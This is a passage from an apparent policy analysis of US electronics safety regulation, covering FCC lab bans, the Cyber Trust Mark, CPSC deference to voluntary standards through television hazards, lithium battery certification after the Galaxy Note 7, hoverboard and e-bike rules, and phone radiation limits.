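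CTA, TIA, the Information Technology Industry Council and three other associations opposed a ban on test laboratories in China in a joint filing (Broadband Breakfast, *Don't Ban Test Labs in China, Tech Industry Says*). The FCC did not impose a ban at first. In April 2026 it instead adopted an incentive, a faster queue for new technologies tested in the United States or in countries that give American laboratories equal treatment. But it also reopened the question of a ban and asked about a $20,000 fee for each device tested elsewhere.

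CTA replied in June that location was a poor guide to risk and that a ban would raise prices and delay products. It said its members expected costs to rise significantly but gave no figure. If the FCC went ahead, CTA wanted at least three years' notice and no effect on devices already approved. TIA supported the security aims and asked for a "measured, targeted approach". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urged the FCC to withdraw recognition from existing laboratories as well as refuse new ones (FDD, 2026).

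The commissioners voted unanimously for a ban on 29 October 2026. Chinese laboratories had tested more than 82% of newly approved devices the year before (Neenan, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, 2026). The ban covers certifiers as well as laboratories in countries that deny reciprocal treatment, and takes effect in December 2028 (ChinaTechNews.com, *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, 2026). That gives companies about 26 months, compared with the one year the FCC suggested when it asked for comments. The associations lost the main argument but may have gained companies more time.

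CTA has a point that the FCC can't tell from a laboratory's address whether its results are accurate. But CTA's preferred alternative, stricter oversight of individual testers, works only if the agency can compel them to answer, and the FCC has struggled to do that in China. A ban should make testers easier to reach. It won't change who pays them, and the faster queue shortens FCC staff review of some test results because of where the tests took place.

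The agency has also begun to reconsider self-approval. In July 2026 it proposed tighter rules for supplier's declarations, a few months after leaving the existing rules unchanged.

### The Cyber Trust Mark

These approvals show little about whether a device can be hacked. In 2024 the FCC created a voluntary security label, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, for wireless household products such as cameras and smart appliances. Buyers will be able to scan a QR code on the label to see how long the manufacturer promises security updates and how to set up the product safely. As with radio approval, private organisations will do most of the work, with several label administrators handling applications and a lead administrator coordinating them.

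The programme lost two of these organisations before it had labelled any products. Neenan (2026) reported that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the lead administrator, had a joint venture with a Chinese company and testing sites in China. A laboratory named UL-CCIC is among the 23 without recognition. CTIA's certification company withdrew as a label administrator in August 2025, and UL Solutions stepped down in December, according to the FCC.

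In April 2026 the agency chose a replacement, the ioXt Alliance, an industry group that already certifies the security of connected devices (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). In October Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge of the programme, hoped that labelled products would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, 2026).

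The FCC is taking comments until 23 December 2026 on how the label should work once products carry it. It proposes that manufacturers renew their certification every three years, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). It is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children. Renewal makes sense because a product that was secure when it left the factory can become insecure when someone finds a new flaw. But the manufacturers with the worst security are the least likely to apply for a voluntary label, and they can keep selling without one.

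## Electronics product standards and the regulator's duty to defer to them

The FCC chose to make its security label voluntary, but the CPSC has less choice, because the law requires it to rely on a voluntary standard when a good enough one exists. Trade associations and their members help write many of these standards, so they can sometimes prevent a federal rule by improving the standard. Televisions are a useful example because they have leaked X-rays, caught fire and fallen on children, and the government dealt with each hazard differently.

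### How deference became law

President Johnson appointed a temporary National Commission on Product Safety to study household hazards and the voluntary standards that covered them. It held 22 days of hearings between 1968 and 1970. *Governing Safety*, a summary of research on the commission, reports that many of the hearings concerned what companies, UL and trade associations were doing without federal intervention. The commission's final report found that incidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year and killed 30,000, figures that a senator repeated at a U.S. Senate hearing. Those totals could include incidents the product didn't cause, such as a fall from a ladder that had no defect. Congress followed the commission's main recommendation to create an independent agency.

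The 1972 Act let the CPSC issue mandatory standards, but the agency first had to invite outsiders to draft them. GAO's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Needs To Issue Safety Standards Faster* (1977) reported that by June 1977, after four years of work, the agency had issued only three safety standards under the Act. GAO, Congress's auditor, blamed the delays on inadequate information about injuries, poor guidance to staff and outside drafters, and the lack of a system for setting priorities.

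In 1981 Congress told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to leave more standard-setting to private bodies. Under the statute, as published on FindLaw, the CPSC must now rely on a voluntary standard if following it would remove the hazard or adequately reduce it, and if most manufacturers are likely to comply. If the agency decides to rely on the standard, it must end its own rulemaking and publish a notice saying so.

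The voluntary standard must already exist, but it need not have taken effect. Under the text on govinfo, a standard exists once the organisation that developed it gives final approval.

Suppose the CPSC proposes a rule on power supplies that overheat. The makers' association can ask the relevant standards committee to copy most of the proposal into a voluntary standard, leave out the most expensive requirement and approve the result before the agency finishes. The CPSC must then decide whether this cheaper version adequately reduces the risk, which is an easier test to pass than matching the proposed rule. The agency must also decide whether makers are likely to comply, and the association can survey its members and forecast that most of them will.

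The association cannot end the rulemaking by itself, because the commissioners of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) decide whether its standard is adequate, after hearing from the public. But to issue a rule anyway, they must formally find that the standard is inadequate, with evidence that will survive a lawsuit. Helping to improve the private standard is usually easier, and the CPSC does this more often than it issues mandatory standards, according to the Congressional Research Service.

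### Naming companies

Publicity is another way the CPSC can put pressure on a company, but section 6(b) of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) limits it. Before the agency releases information that would let the public identify a manufacturer, it generally has to send the company a summary, allow at least 15 days for comments (30 before 2008), and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. Since 1981 it has also had to keep most of the information in companies' own hazard reports confidential, unless the company consents, the agency brings a formal case or accepts a settlement, or it finds that public safety requires disclosure.

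In 1974, the CPSC collected accident reports from television makers, and two consumer groups requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency was ready to release the reports in 1975, but the makers sued. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the safeguards in section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act apply to such requests too.

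These limits are reasonable in that a mistaken fire warning could ruin a small manufacturer. They delay warnings to customers of uncooperative companies, but matter much less when a company cooperates. In September 1973, the CPSC named Zenith in a warning two days after the company learned that some of its colour sets might catch fire. The warning covered 12,000 sets and included Zenith's promise of free repairs.

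Deferring to voluntary standards makes the notice period more likely to apply. Section 6(b) lets the agency skip that period when it has reason to believe that a product violates a mandatory rule, but not when the product violates only a voluntary standard.

### X-rays from colour sets

A colour television with a picture tube accelerates electrons through about 25,000 volts, and they give off X-rays when they strike glass or metal. Leaded glass and simple shielding stop nearly all of the X-rays. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), a private body chartered by Congress, recommended limiting X-ray exposure to 0.5 milliroentgens an hour at about 5 centimetres from the set's surface. UL's limit was five times as high until September 1967, according to Radio-Electronics' *What You Should Know About X-Ray Radiation in TV Sets* (1967).

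By then the weakness of voluntary limits was national news. General Electric had moved a voltage-regulating tube into a recess in the chassis of its 1967 television models, and X-rays escaped downwards through the tube's socket. Tran (2006), in *The Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of 1968*, recounts that the company told federal radiation officials in January 1967 but ran more studies before it recalled 90,000 sets in May. No law required it to take either step. Officials first said they had no evidence of excessive exposure, then admitted that people who sat close to a set, or kept one high up, could have received too much.

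The Electronic Industries Association, whose consumer group later grew into CTA, organised tests of more than 500 colour sets. They covered chassis types that made up about 95% of the colour sets in use, and none exceeded the limit under normal operating conditions.

The health department of Suffolk County, New York, surveyed 5,000 television sets from 37 manufacturers in people's homes over 14 months. It found that 20% emitted X-rays above the limit, including at least one set of every brand, according to Radio-Electronics' *TV X-Rays Are Back* (1969).

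Both results could be accurate. Many of the offending sets in Suffolk County ran at 32,000 to 38,000 volts, well above normal, because of faults or poor adjustment. The magazine's 1967 article suggested that X-ray output rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so a set that just met the limit at 25,000 volts would emit about 1.2 milliroentgens an hour at 38,000. But the average offending set emitted 2 to 5. *The Color TV X-Ray Problem* (Radio-Electronics, 1968), by the magazine's editor, gave a much steeper estimate, in which a rise from 25,000 to 30,000 volts could multiply the output by 10 to 20. If that is closer to the truth, a test under normal conditions reveals very little about a faulty set.

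Suffolk County's figure may still be too high for the country as a whole. A federal survey of 1,124 colour sets around Washington in the winter of 1967–68 found measurable radiation from only 268, although two of those exceeded the top of the instrument's scale. At Suffolk's rate, about 225 of the sets surveyed would have been over the limit, which is more than four in five of those with a measurable reading.

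NCRP (1968) acknowledged that some sets, particularly colour ones, had not met its recommendation, and that there were legitimate questions about what "normal operating conditions" meant.

The House passed a radiation bill by 382 votes to 0, and the Senate strengthened it. The Electronic Industries Association paid for a lobbying campaign led by J. Edward Day, a former Postmaster General. The final Act allowed factory inspections only in limited circumstances, in wording that came almost verbatim from Day. It also left out protection for assembly workers, gave manufacturers more time to comply, dropped a requirement to review standards every two years and cut the maximum penalty from $400,000 to $300,000.

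However, the association did not stop the government from setting enforceable limits, and manufacturers still had to repair or replace defective products. The federal television limit applied to sets made after 15 January 1970. It used the NCRP's figure of 0.5, but inspectors tested sets against it under adverse operating conditions, as FDA's *Television Radiation* explains. Manufacturers had to declare that their sets complied, describe their testing to the government and keep records.

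Tran calls the result a remarkable success because all 259 sets that the government tested in the standard's second phase met its requirements. The comparison with the Washington survey is weaker than it looks, because that survey counted sets with measurable radiation rather than sets that passed a test. The magazine's editor also thought that manufacturers had fixed their new models by November 1968, more than a year before the limit took effect. They made those changes while Congress was legislating, so the threat of a law probably explains part of the improvement.

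The rule made a clearer difference to faulty sets. In 1974 the FDA, which by then ran the programme, removed a component from a colour television to imitate a breakdown and measured X-rays above the limit. Further tests implicated 300,000 to 400,000 sets. Matsushita and two retailers argued that this failure had never happened and probably never would, but the FDA refused them an exemption and the companies agreed to a recall. The sets might well have passed a test under normal conditions. The 1968 cap on penalties limited the fine to at most a dollar a set, so the main penalty was the cost of the recall.

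The FDA says there is no evidence that X-rays from televisions injured anyone, and that it has not found sets that break the limit in normal home use. The benefit of the limit was therefore lower exposure, and the hazard disappeared with flat screens, which cannot emit X-rays.

### Television fires

The National Commission on Product Safety asked television manufacturers about fires and hired a contractor to analyse their answers. In January 1970 it announced that colour sets had about 40 smoke and fire incidents for every one in black-and-white sets, according to *Color Television on Fire* (Beaver, 2023). The commission praised the industry's efforts and withheld the manufacturers' names. Frederick Schmitt, a set owner, complained to Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, that the government was protecting "the alleged culprits". Consumers Union could not get the names either.

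The ratio is approximate. John I. Thompson and Company's *Analysis of Manufacturers' Reported Data on Fire and Smoke Incidents* reports that the companies' data were incomplete in places and not strictly comparable, so the contractor had to make assumptions. Owners of newer and more expensive colour sets may also have been more likely to complain. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of forty to one. Some of the fires were deadly, including one before the 1973 Zenith warning that killed several members of a family.

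In March 1974 the CPSC decided to develop a mandatory standard for televisions. It held hearings that April and then invited outsiders to draft it, as the Act required. The commission chose UL, which already published voluntary standards for televisions, and gave it until 16 October 1975 to draft a standard covering fire, shock, imploding picture tubes and mechanical failures (CPSC, 1975). Consumers and industry representatives were to help.

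The agency never issued the rule. In the meantime, UL added a stringent flammability test for cabinets to its voluntary standard, UL 1410. Fire Engineering's *TV Fire Ruling Aborted* reports that when the CPSC dropped the proceeding, it said manufacturers had built almost 90% of plastic cabinets to pass that test since 1977. UL's standard also included more than 95% of the requirements in the proposed rule. These reasons for dropping the rule closely match the two tests in the 1981 amendments.

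The threat of a federal rule probably helped bring about the change, but manufacturers also had other reasons to act. They had recalled more than 144,000 sets for inspection since May 1973, according to the CPSC, and insurers were trying to recover their losses. One insurer's lawyer wrote to Consumers Union in 1970 about an $11,000 claim for a house fire, which he blamed on a colour set that caught fire at night while switched off.

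The CPSC also cited laboratory tests that showed how hard it was to keep a cabinet fire burning. In related work for the agency at the National Bureau of Standards, Rogers and Evans (1979) deliberately short-circuited parts of four televisions. Some components exceeded 500°C, but none produced flames. Rogers and Evans did not try to imitate arcing or glowing connections, and said they had not covered every electrical failure. None of the four sets had the "instant on" feature, which kept a set partly powered while it was off, so the tests could not settle claims like the one in the lawyer's letter.

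The fire figures don't show how much UL's stricter test helped. The CPSC reported an apparent decline and said 11,000 home fires and 160 deaths seemed to be associated with televisions, but Fire Engineering's report does not give the period these figures cover. The only figure from before the change is an estimate that television fires sent about 100 people to emergency rooms in 1973, which counts injured people rather than fires. Televisions were also changing. All four sets in the 1979 tests used solid-state circuits, which run cooler than the vacuum tubes they replaced, so if fires did decline, some of the decline would probably have happened without the new test.

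### Televisions that fall

The CPSC estimated that mechanical failures in televisions sent about 12,000 people to emergency rooms in 1973, some 120 times as many as fires did. Mechanical failures included more than falling sets, but the CPSC's 1975 request for a draft standard listed unstable stands among the hazards. When the agency abandoned the rule, most of its reported reasons concerned fire. UL's standard may have covered some of the mechanical risks, but the share of requirements it contained is a poor guide to the share of injuries it could prevent.

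A standard for the television alone can only partly prevent tip-overs, because the risk also depends on the furniture under the set, whether anyone has strapped it to a wall, and whether a child climbs up to reach it. Safety campaigns can encourage parents to use straps, but families still have to install them. Flat screens changed the hazard without any rule. They weigh far less than tube sets of the same size and can hang on a wall, but they are also easier for a small child to pull over, and some families moved their old tube set onto a bedroom dresser when they bought a new television. Injuries could therefore have risen for a time during the switch even if the voluntary standard and the campaigns were working.

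### Is deference a good rule?

The easiest advantage of private standards to demonstrate is speed. Manufacturers were building most of their television cabinets to meet UL's test within about three years of the CPSC's decision to write a rule, and the agency never finished its own. Private committees also know more about the products. The 1979 researchers had four months and four televisions, and they chose the brands partly according to whether the dealer would accept a government purchase order. Manufacturers had years of repair records and could test every model they made.

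The weakest part of the supporters' case is their claim that companies follow voluntary standards, because hardly anyone checks. Supporters point out that many retailers demand proof of compliance and that a company that ignores a standard risks losing a lawsuit. U.S. Congress (1990) ordered the CPSC to devise procedures for monitoring compliance with the standards it relies on. In 2012 the GAO reported that compliance was not routinely tracked, although people in the industry generally considered it high.

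In a 1970 survey of 4,700 microwave ovens, 10% leaked more radiation than the industry's voluntary limit allowed, according to Tran. Manufacturers then corrected an estimated 10,000 ovens likely to exceed the limit, a year before a mandatory one took effect. Tran also found that the fixes for early radiation hazards were typically cheap and easy, but that companies had little incentive to make them without enforceable limits.

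A 90% compliance rate is also less impressive if the worst products are in the other 10%. A manufacturer that uses the cheapest plastic gains the most from ignoring a flammability test, and it is free to do so if the standard is voluntary. The CPSC can still pursue dangerous products one at a time, but it has to show that each is defective, which is harder than showing that it failed a mandatory test.

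Congress could keep most of the advantages and reduce this problem by letting the CPSC make a good private standard mandatory, as it already does for baby products. Manufacturers would still supply the engineering, and those that already complied would face little extra cost.

### The CPSC in 2026

In August 2025 the CPSC announced that it would withdraw several existing and pending rulemakings, including proposals that had been on its agenda for years without final action and some that Congress had told it not to finish. The agency would now act where mandatory standards were "truly necessary", according to the announcement, *CPSC Withdraws Rules That Are Outdated, Fail to Advance Safety* (The Auto Channel, 2025).

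Withdrawing proposals that had been idle for years may not change much at first, because manufacturers had probably stopped worrying about them. The wider policy matters more, because it gives associations less reason to expect a federal rule if they don't tighten a voluntary standard. Television makers in the 1970s, by contrast, faced public hearings, a deadline for a draft rule and an agency pushing for recalls. Lawsuits and retailers' demands still put some pressure on associations today.

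The agency regained a quorum in September 2026, so it can issue rules. After more than a year of cuts, it may struggle with the technical work that deference requires, such as sending engineers to private committees and testing products to see whether a standard reduces injuries. Without that work, the commissioners have to judge whether a standard is adequate largely from what the industry tells them.

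## Lithium batteries: three routes from a written standard to a safer product

Few people check whether manufacturers follow voluntary standards, so a battery standard does little unless someone who can block sales requires it. In the United States, mobile carriers demanded a trade association's certificate before they would sell a phone, the CPSC threatened to seize hoverboards that did not meet a private standard, and New York City banned the sale of uncertified e-bike batteries.

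### How a lithium cell overheats

A lithium-ion cell contains two strips of coated metal foil, called electrodes, with a thin plastic separator between them and a flammable liquid around them. If the electrodes touch, a large current flows through the point of contact and heats it. The heat melts the separator nearby, so more of the electrodes touch. Once the cell is hot enough, its chemicals react and produce more heat, and the cell can catch fire within seconds. Engineers call this thermal runaway.

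In *Cell Phone Batteries* (2005), CPSC and CTIA warned phone owners that crushing or puncturing a battery could cause a short circuit inside it. Stray metal particles from the factory can also cause one, and overcharging can deposit lithium metal that pierces the separator. A battery pack therefore includes a circuit that stops charging when the voltage, current or temperature leaves the safe range.

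UL's *Standard for Lithium Batteries* (2012) covers the cell alone. A laboratory short-circuits, crushes, heats and overcharges samples, and none may explode or catch fire. The standard for phone batteries, IEEE 1725, comes from an association of engineers. It covers the cell, the pack, the charging controls and the whole system, according to *Samsung tested batteries in house, Note 7 banned from U.S. commercial aircraft* (Nelson, 2016).

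Tests on samples are good at finding a bad design but poor at finding a rare manufacturing flaw. If one cell in 20,000 will fail, a laboratory that tests 1,000 cells has only about a 5% chance of testing a bad one (1 − 0.99995^1,000).

### The certificate that carriers wanted

By May 2005 CTIA and IEEE had formed a working group on phone batteries, with the CPSC as a member. More than 50 carriers and manufacturers wrote IEEE 1725 in 18 months, according to IEEE SA's *Corporate Program Case Study*, and IEEE published it in 2006.

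CTIA built a certification programme on the standard. It authorises laboratories to test a manufacturer's cells, packs and chargers and to inspect the cell factory once a year. When UL (2009) joined the programme as a laboratory, it called certification "an essential requirement for selling to telecom service providers in North America". The leading carriers imposed this requirement, and a phone maker they turned away lost much of the American market. Many of the carriers and phone makers belonged to CTIA, so the association was certifying some members' products for the benefit of other members.

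By October 2016 the programme had 28 laboratories outside the phone makers, and CTIA had certified more than 1,500 batteries. Eddie Forouzan, a member of the committee that wrote the standard, told the Wall Street Journal that failures had fallen from parts per million to parts per billion since the early 2000s, when cheap batteries flooded the market. Nelson's report gives no data for this claim. Forouzan was well placed to know, but he was judging his own work, and manufacturers would probably have improved their factories somewhat anyway.

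The CPSC's records can't settle the matter. Douglas Lee, the engineer who managed the agency's battery project, searched its incident reports from January 2012 to January 2017 for battery and charging problems and found 2,594 under telephones and their accessories (Lee 2018, *Status Report on High Energy Density Batteries Project*). But he warned that the raw reports included duplicates and were unfit for statistical analysis.

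### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 went on sale on 19 August 2016, and reports of fires soon followed. On 2 September, Samsung offered to exchange phones containing cells from one supplier, Samsung SDI, for phones with another supplier's cells (Humrick, 2017, *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires*). The formal US recall covered about 1 million phones (CPSC, 2016, *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards*). Samsung had received 92 reports of overheating, including 26 of burns and 55 of property damage.

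Replacement phones caught fire too, and in October the agency extended the recall to every Note 7, about 1.9 million phones. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) lists 96 reports of overheating, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage. Of the 96 overheating reports, 23 were new since September, which leaves only 73 of the original 92, and the number of burns had halved. The CPSC did not explain these changes, so the totals are approximate. Even so, 96 reports for 1.9 million phones is about 50 per million in under two months, thousands of times higher than a few parts per billion.

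Samsung tested the Galaxy Note 7's batteries in a laboratory it had run with CTIA's approval since 2009, and found no fault in either the original or the replacement phones, according to Telecompaper's *Samsung self-tested Galaxy Note 7 batteries* (2016). CTIA said Samsung was the only manufacturer to use its own laboratory for this certification. Time reported that Motorola tested batteries in-house but then sent them to outside laboratories. Tom Sawanobori, CTIA's chief technology officer, said manufacturers usually ran their test laboratories separately from the rest of the business and that CTIA checked their quality. He also said the Note 7 was the first problem in more than 1,500 certifications.

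In January 2017 Samsung announced the cause, after investigations that also involved UL, the engineering consultancy Exponent and the testing company TÜV Rheinland (Samsung, 2017). Samsung's own tests used 200,000 phones and 30,000 extra batteries, according to *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation*.

Exponent found a different defect in each supplier's cells. In the original cells, the pouch was too small and damaged the electrodes at one corner. Every cell that Samsung and Exponent examined had this damage. In the replacement cells, some welds on the positive electrode's metal tab were tall enough to reach the negative electrode, and some cells lacked the insulating tape that should have covered the tab.

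### Whether an outside laboratory would have caught the faults

An outside laboratory might have caught the fault in the original cells. An X-ray of a single cell was enough to show the damage, but Samsung's quality checks included neither X-rays nor taking batteries apart. IEEE 1725 already had a clause on dissecting cells after repeated charging, so a careful outside examiner could have noticed the crushed corner. However, Lee proposed the corner checks that would have directed the examiner there, among other additions, only after the recall. An outside examiner would also have found it somewhat easier than a Samsung employee to report bad news about a flagship phone, although Samsung would still have been paying for the test.

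Certification would almost certainly not have caught the fault in the replacement cells. Exponent, an outside firm, examined that supplier's cells during the first investigation and found nothing wrong with their design or manufacture. The bad welds appeared in cells the supplier made later, so certification tests on early samples would have missed them. A yearly factory inspection is also of little use for a phone that was on sale for under two months. Regular checks on cells as they left the production line would have had a much better chance of finding the bad welds.

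The ownership of Samsung's laboratory therefore mattered less than the news coverage suggested. Lee still listed the independence of the certification programme as an issue in slides he presented to CTIA's battery group in April 2017, and he suggested reviewing whether the process was equivalent to third-party certification.

By January 2017, owners had responded to the recall for 97% of the phones. CPSC chairman Elliot Kaye credited Samsung and the wireless carriers, and contrasted the result with the "dangerously low" response to many other recalls (Kaye, 2017, *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*). Carriers know who their customers are, so a market that sells through them has an advantage after a failure as well as before a sale. Kaye also said that Samsung had put more people on this one problem than the CPSC employed in total.

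### How CTIA and IEEE responded

The most important change was to the standard, which IEEE had not revised since 2011. At the April 2017 meeting, Lee asked for checks on the welds, the insulating tape and the clearance at the cell's corners, and for new tests in which a laboratory drops, hits and bends the phone, then takes it apart.

Participants then disagreed over IEEE's plan to restrict the revision to companies that paid for corporate membership. Mark Sargent, CTIA's vice president for certification, supported the plan because the revision needed the money. At a meeting recorded in *IEEE P1725 Working Group Meeting* (Lee, 2018), Motorola Solutions and the battery maker ATL argued that safety required open participation. A representative of a large cell manufacturer said the company would withdraw if the rules limited input from its suppliers. IEEE kept the membership fee.

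The fee was a particular problem for the CPSC, because the law allows its staff to take part only in open meetings. Its staff had helped with the original standard without a vote. The chair offered to name them as technical experts so they wouldn't have to pay, but Lee replied that agency policy would probably forbid that too. The group also discussed the standard's official purpose, the "qualification, quality, and reliability" of batteries. IEEE 1725 is not formally a safety standard, even though it was the main test of whether a phone battery was safe enough to sell.

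According to IEEE SA, IEEE authorised the revision in February 2018 and published it in August 2021, almost five years after the first recall. CTIA's programme still uses IEEE 1725, as its current laboratory rules show (CTIA Certification, 2026).

An earlier version of those rules, CTIA Certification's *Policies and Procedures for Authorized Test Labs* (2024), gives the most detail on independence. Auditors of battery factories must be free from commercial and financial pressures that could affect their work. A laboratory must also be a CTIA member, hold outside accreditation, pay $3,000 a year for each location and attend every meeting of the battery group. Neither the authorisation steps nor the battery laboratory requirements exclude a laboratory owned by a phone maker, although its staff might struggle to show that they were free from commercial pressure.

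CTIA appoints an expert to visit laboratories that measure how well a phone's antenna performs, but a committee reviews battery laboratories remotely. The reason may be technical, since antenna measurements depend heavily on the room, but it is odd to check antenna laboratories more closely than battery laboratories after the Note 7 battery fires.

### Hoverboards and the CPSC's letter

Hoverboards, two-wheeled boards that balance themselves, became a fire hazard in late 2015. Small importers and online brands sold many of them, so no small group of buyers could demand a certificate as the phone carriers had. In January 2016, UL published UL 2272, a preliminary set of tests for hoverboards' electrical systems.

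On 18 February the CPSC's acting compliance director wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers, reporting 52 hoverboard fires in 24 states since 1 December and more than $2 million in property damage (Howell, 2016). He said his staff considered any hoverboard that did not meet UL 2272 to be defective, and that they might have such boards seized at the border or seek a recall. No hoverboard on the market met the standard at the time, according to ABC7 Chicago's *CPSC* (2016), so the letter applied to every one on sale.

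The letter gave a voluntary standard much of the force of a mandatory one within weeks, and the CPSC did not have to find UL's standard inadequate first. But a letter from staff is not law, so a company could have refused to cooperate and made the agency prove its case.

Few companies seem to have taken that chance. In July 2016 ten firms recalled about 501,000 hoverboards, according to CPSC (2016). UL published the full standard that November, after CPSC staff had contributed data on real fires. Lee (2016) pressed UL to put the requirements into effect as soon as possible.

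In another letter two years after the first, Robert Kaye (2018), by then the compliance director, counted 283 incidents since December 2015, with 15 burn injuries, 7 cases of smoke inhalation and the loss of six homes. Two children had died in March 2017 in a house fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which local officials blamed on a charging hoverboard that did not meet the standard.

The two letters report 52 fires in the 79 days before the first letter, or about 20 a month, and 231 more incidents over the next 716 days, or about 10 a month. The later count also includes overheating without fire, so the fall in fires was probably larger. The comparison is rough, though. The earlier period included Christmas, when many people would have been charging new boards. The recall also took boards out of use, and neither letter gives the number still in people's homes.

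Kaye wrote that the incidents "overwhelmingly" involved boards that did not meet the standard, but this is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems. No board complied in February 2016, so most boards in use must have been non-compliant for some time afterward, and they would have caused most of the fires even if compliance made no difference. To measure the benefit, the CPSC would have needed to know how many compliant boards people owned. The engineering case is stronger because UL 2272 tests the whole electrical system, including the controls that prevent overcharging.

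In December 2022 the CPSC sent a similar letter to more than 2,000 manufacturers and importers. It covered e-bikes and e-scooters as well as hoverboards, and named a newer UL standard for e-bikes, UL 2849. A letter like this can influence what companies sell next, but it does nothing about batteries people already own. In 2023 battery fires killed 18 people in New York City.

### New York City's e-bike law

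Many of New York's delivery workers buy cheap copies of branded e-bike batteries as spares so they can ride for long hours, according to the New York Daily News (2025). They often charge them at home. The city's Local Law 39 of 2023, which took effect that September, bans shops from selling or renting e-bike batteries that an independent product-safety tester has not certified.

Enforcement had already proved difficult in the city. In May 2023 fire inspectors returned to a Chinatown e-bike shop that they had cited for charging batteries through extension cords. They saw no batteries charging and cleared the shop without checking its stock. THE CITY (2023) reported that a fire there on 20 June killed four people. The fire department then inspected 234 sites by the end of November and found violations at 139. At 106 of those, someone was charging batteries in a building where people lived.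 When THE CITY published these figures, the consumer protection department had issued 82 summonses under the new sales ban. The NYC Mayor's Office later announced that two further laws had given the fire department power to enforce the ban as well.

Deaths fell quickly. The city's fire department counted 18 deaths from lithium-ion batteries in 2023 and 6 in 2024 (FDNY, 2025), and ULSE's *Deaths from NYC E-Bike Fires Fell to One in 2025* reports one e-bike fire death in 2025. ULSE, the UL organisation that writes the standards, has an interest in the law's success, but its page also credits a trade-in scheme for delivery workers, public battery-swapping sites and safety training.

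Fires did not fall as much as deaths did. The New York Daily News reported that battery fires in buildings rose by more than half while deaths fell. Streetsblog NYC's *The Ire This Time* (2025) gives 268 battery fires and 150 injuries in 2023, and 130 fires and 29 injuries in 2025 up to early September. At that rate, 2025 would have ended with about 190 fires, a fall of roughly 30%, compared with more than 90% for deaths.

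If certified batteries were the main reason for the improvement, fires should have fallen about as fast as deaths. Other measures could have saved lives without preventing fires. In 2024 the fire department carried out nearly 600 inspections, had some dangerous buildings vacated and spent $1 million on advertising, according to citymeetings.nyc's *FDNY reports significant reduction in lithium-ion battery fire fatalities* (2025). The advertisements urged people not to charge batteries overnight and to keep e-bikes outside, where a failing battery is much less likely to kill anyone than in a hallway.

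The death figures are also small enough for a single fire to change the trend. The Chinatown fire caused four of the 18 deaths in 2023. Streetsblog NYC suggests that deaths peaked that year partly because many batteries from 2020 and 2021 were reaching the end of their useful lives. Deaths might therefore have fallen somewhat without a new law.

The sales ban probably helped more later, as certified batteries replaced worn-out ones. That timing would fit the drop in fires in 2025 better than the drop in deaths in 2024. But the ban applies to sellers, so a worker who already owned an unsafe battery could keep using it. In September 2025 the city was seeking the power to confiscate such batteries, which would shift much of the policy's cost to some of the city's poorest workers.

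### Speed, cheap imports and independent testing

The CPSC's letter was the fastest route. It came less than three months after the agency began counting hoverboard fires, and a recall of half a million boards followed five months later. The agency could move this quickly because UL had issued preliminary tests well before a full committee approved a standard. New York could also act quickly because UL had already written an e-bike standard. The phone industry was fast at first, taking 18 months to write IEEE 1725 and 17 months to revise it in 2011, but the revision after the Note 7 took three and a half years from authorisation to publication. IEEE SA attributes the earlier speed to the companies' commitment and to paid project management. The later revision also charged its participants, so money alone was not enough to keep the work fast.

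None of the three routes deals fully with cheap imports. The carriers' requirement covers the batteries that come with the phones they sell. Owners can later have a repair shop fit another manufacturer's battery, as UL Solutions' *Safety Concerns of Aftermarket Smartphone Replacement Lithium-Ion Batteries* describes, and no carrier has to approve it. CTIA and the CPSC were already warning about counterfeits in 2005.

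The CPSC has the best legal tools here because it can work with customs officers to stop products at the border, but its capacity is small. Lee reports that its engineers completed 71 safety assessments of hoverboards and similar devices in about two years from December 2015, which supported recalls of 522,000 products in 21 separate actions. New York can inspect a shop in Queens, but it has much less control over a website that ships batteries from abroad.

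New York and the CPSC did better than CTIA at keeping testers independent of manufacturers. New York requires certification by an outside tester, and Robert Kaye told companies in his 2018 letter for the CPSC that they could use any accredited third-party certifier, not only UL. CTIA accepted tests from a manufacturer's own laboratory. In each case, though, the manufacturer pays for the test, as it does at the FCC-recognised laboratories that test radio equipment. UL also sells tests against its own standards, which gives it an incentive to favour wider testing requirements. That may raise costs for buyers, but it is less dangerous than an incentive to pass bad batteries.

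## Phone radiation limits: who sets them and who pays for the research

Unlike a battery fire, any harm from phone radiation would probably appear years later, as an illness that also has other causes, and no recall or fire inspection would catch it. Phone owners therefore depend on a limit that every model must meet before sale, and on periodic checks that the limit is still right. The FCC sets the limit, but it is not a health agency and took the numbers from private standards bodies. Mobile industry trade associations have paid for some of the research on whether phones are safe.

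### What the limit measures

Phones communicate by radio waves. The X-rays that leaked from colour televisions can damage DNA by stripping electrons from atoms, but radio waves lack the energy to do this. At high enough levels, radio waves heat tissue, much as a microwave oven heats food.

Regulators measure exposure by the specific absorption rate, the power that each kilogram of tissue absorbs. The FCC's limit for a phone is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over any one gram of tissue. At that limit, the tissue would warm by about 1.6°C in an hour if no heat escaped, but blood carries much of the heat away. A separate whole-body limit of 0.08 watts per kilogram allows 5.6 watts for a 70-kilogram person.

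A limit averaged over one gram of tissue is stricter than the same limit averaged over ten, because tissue absorbs energy unevenly. Suppose one gram absorbs 3 watts per kilogram and the nine grams around it absorb 1 watt per kilogram. The first gram alone exceeds the limit, but the ten-gram average is 1.2, which would pass.

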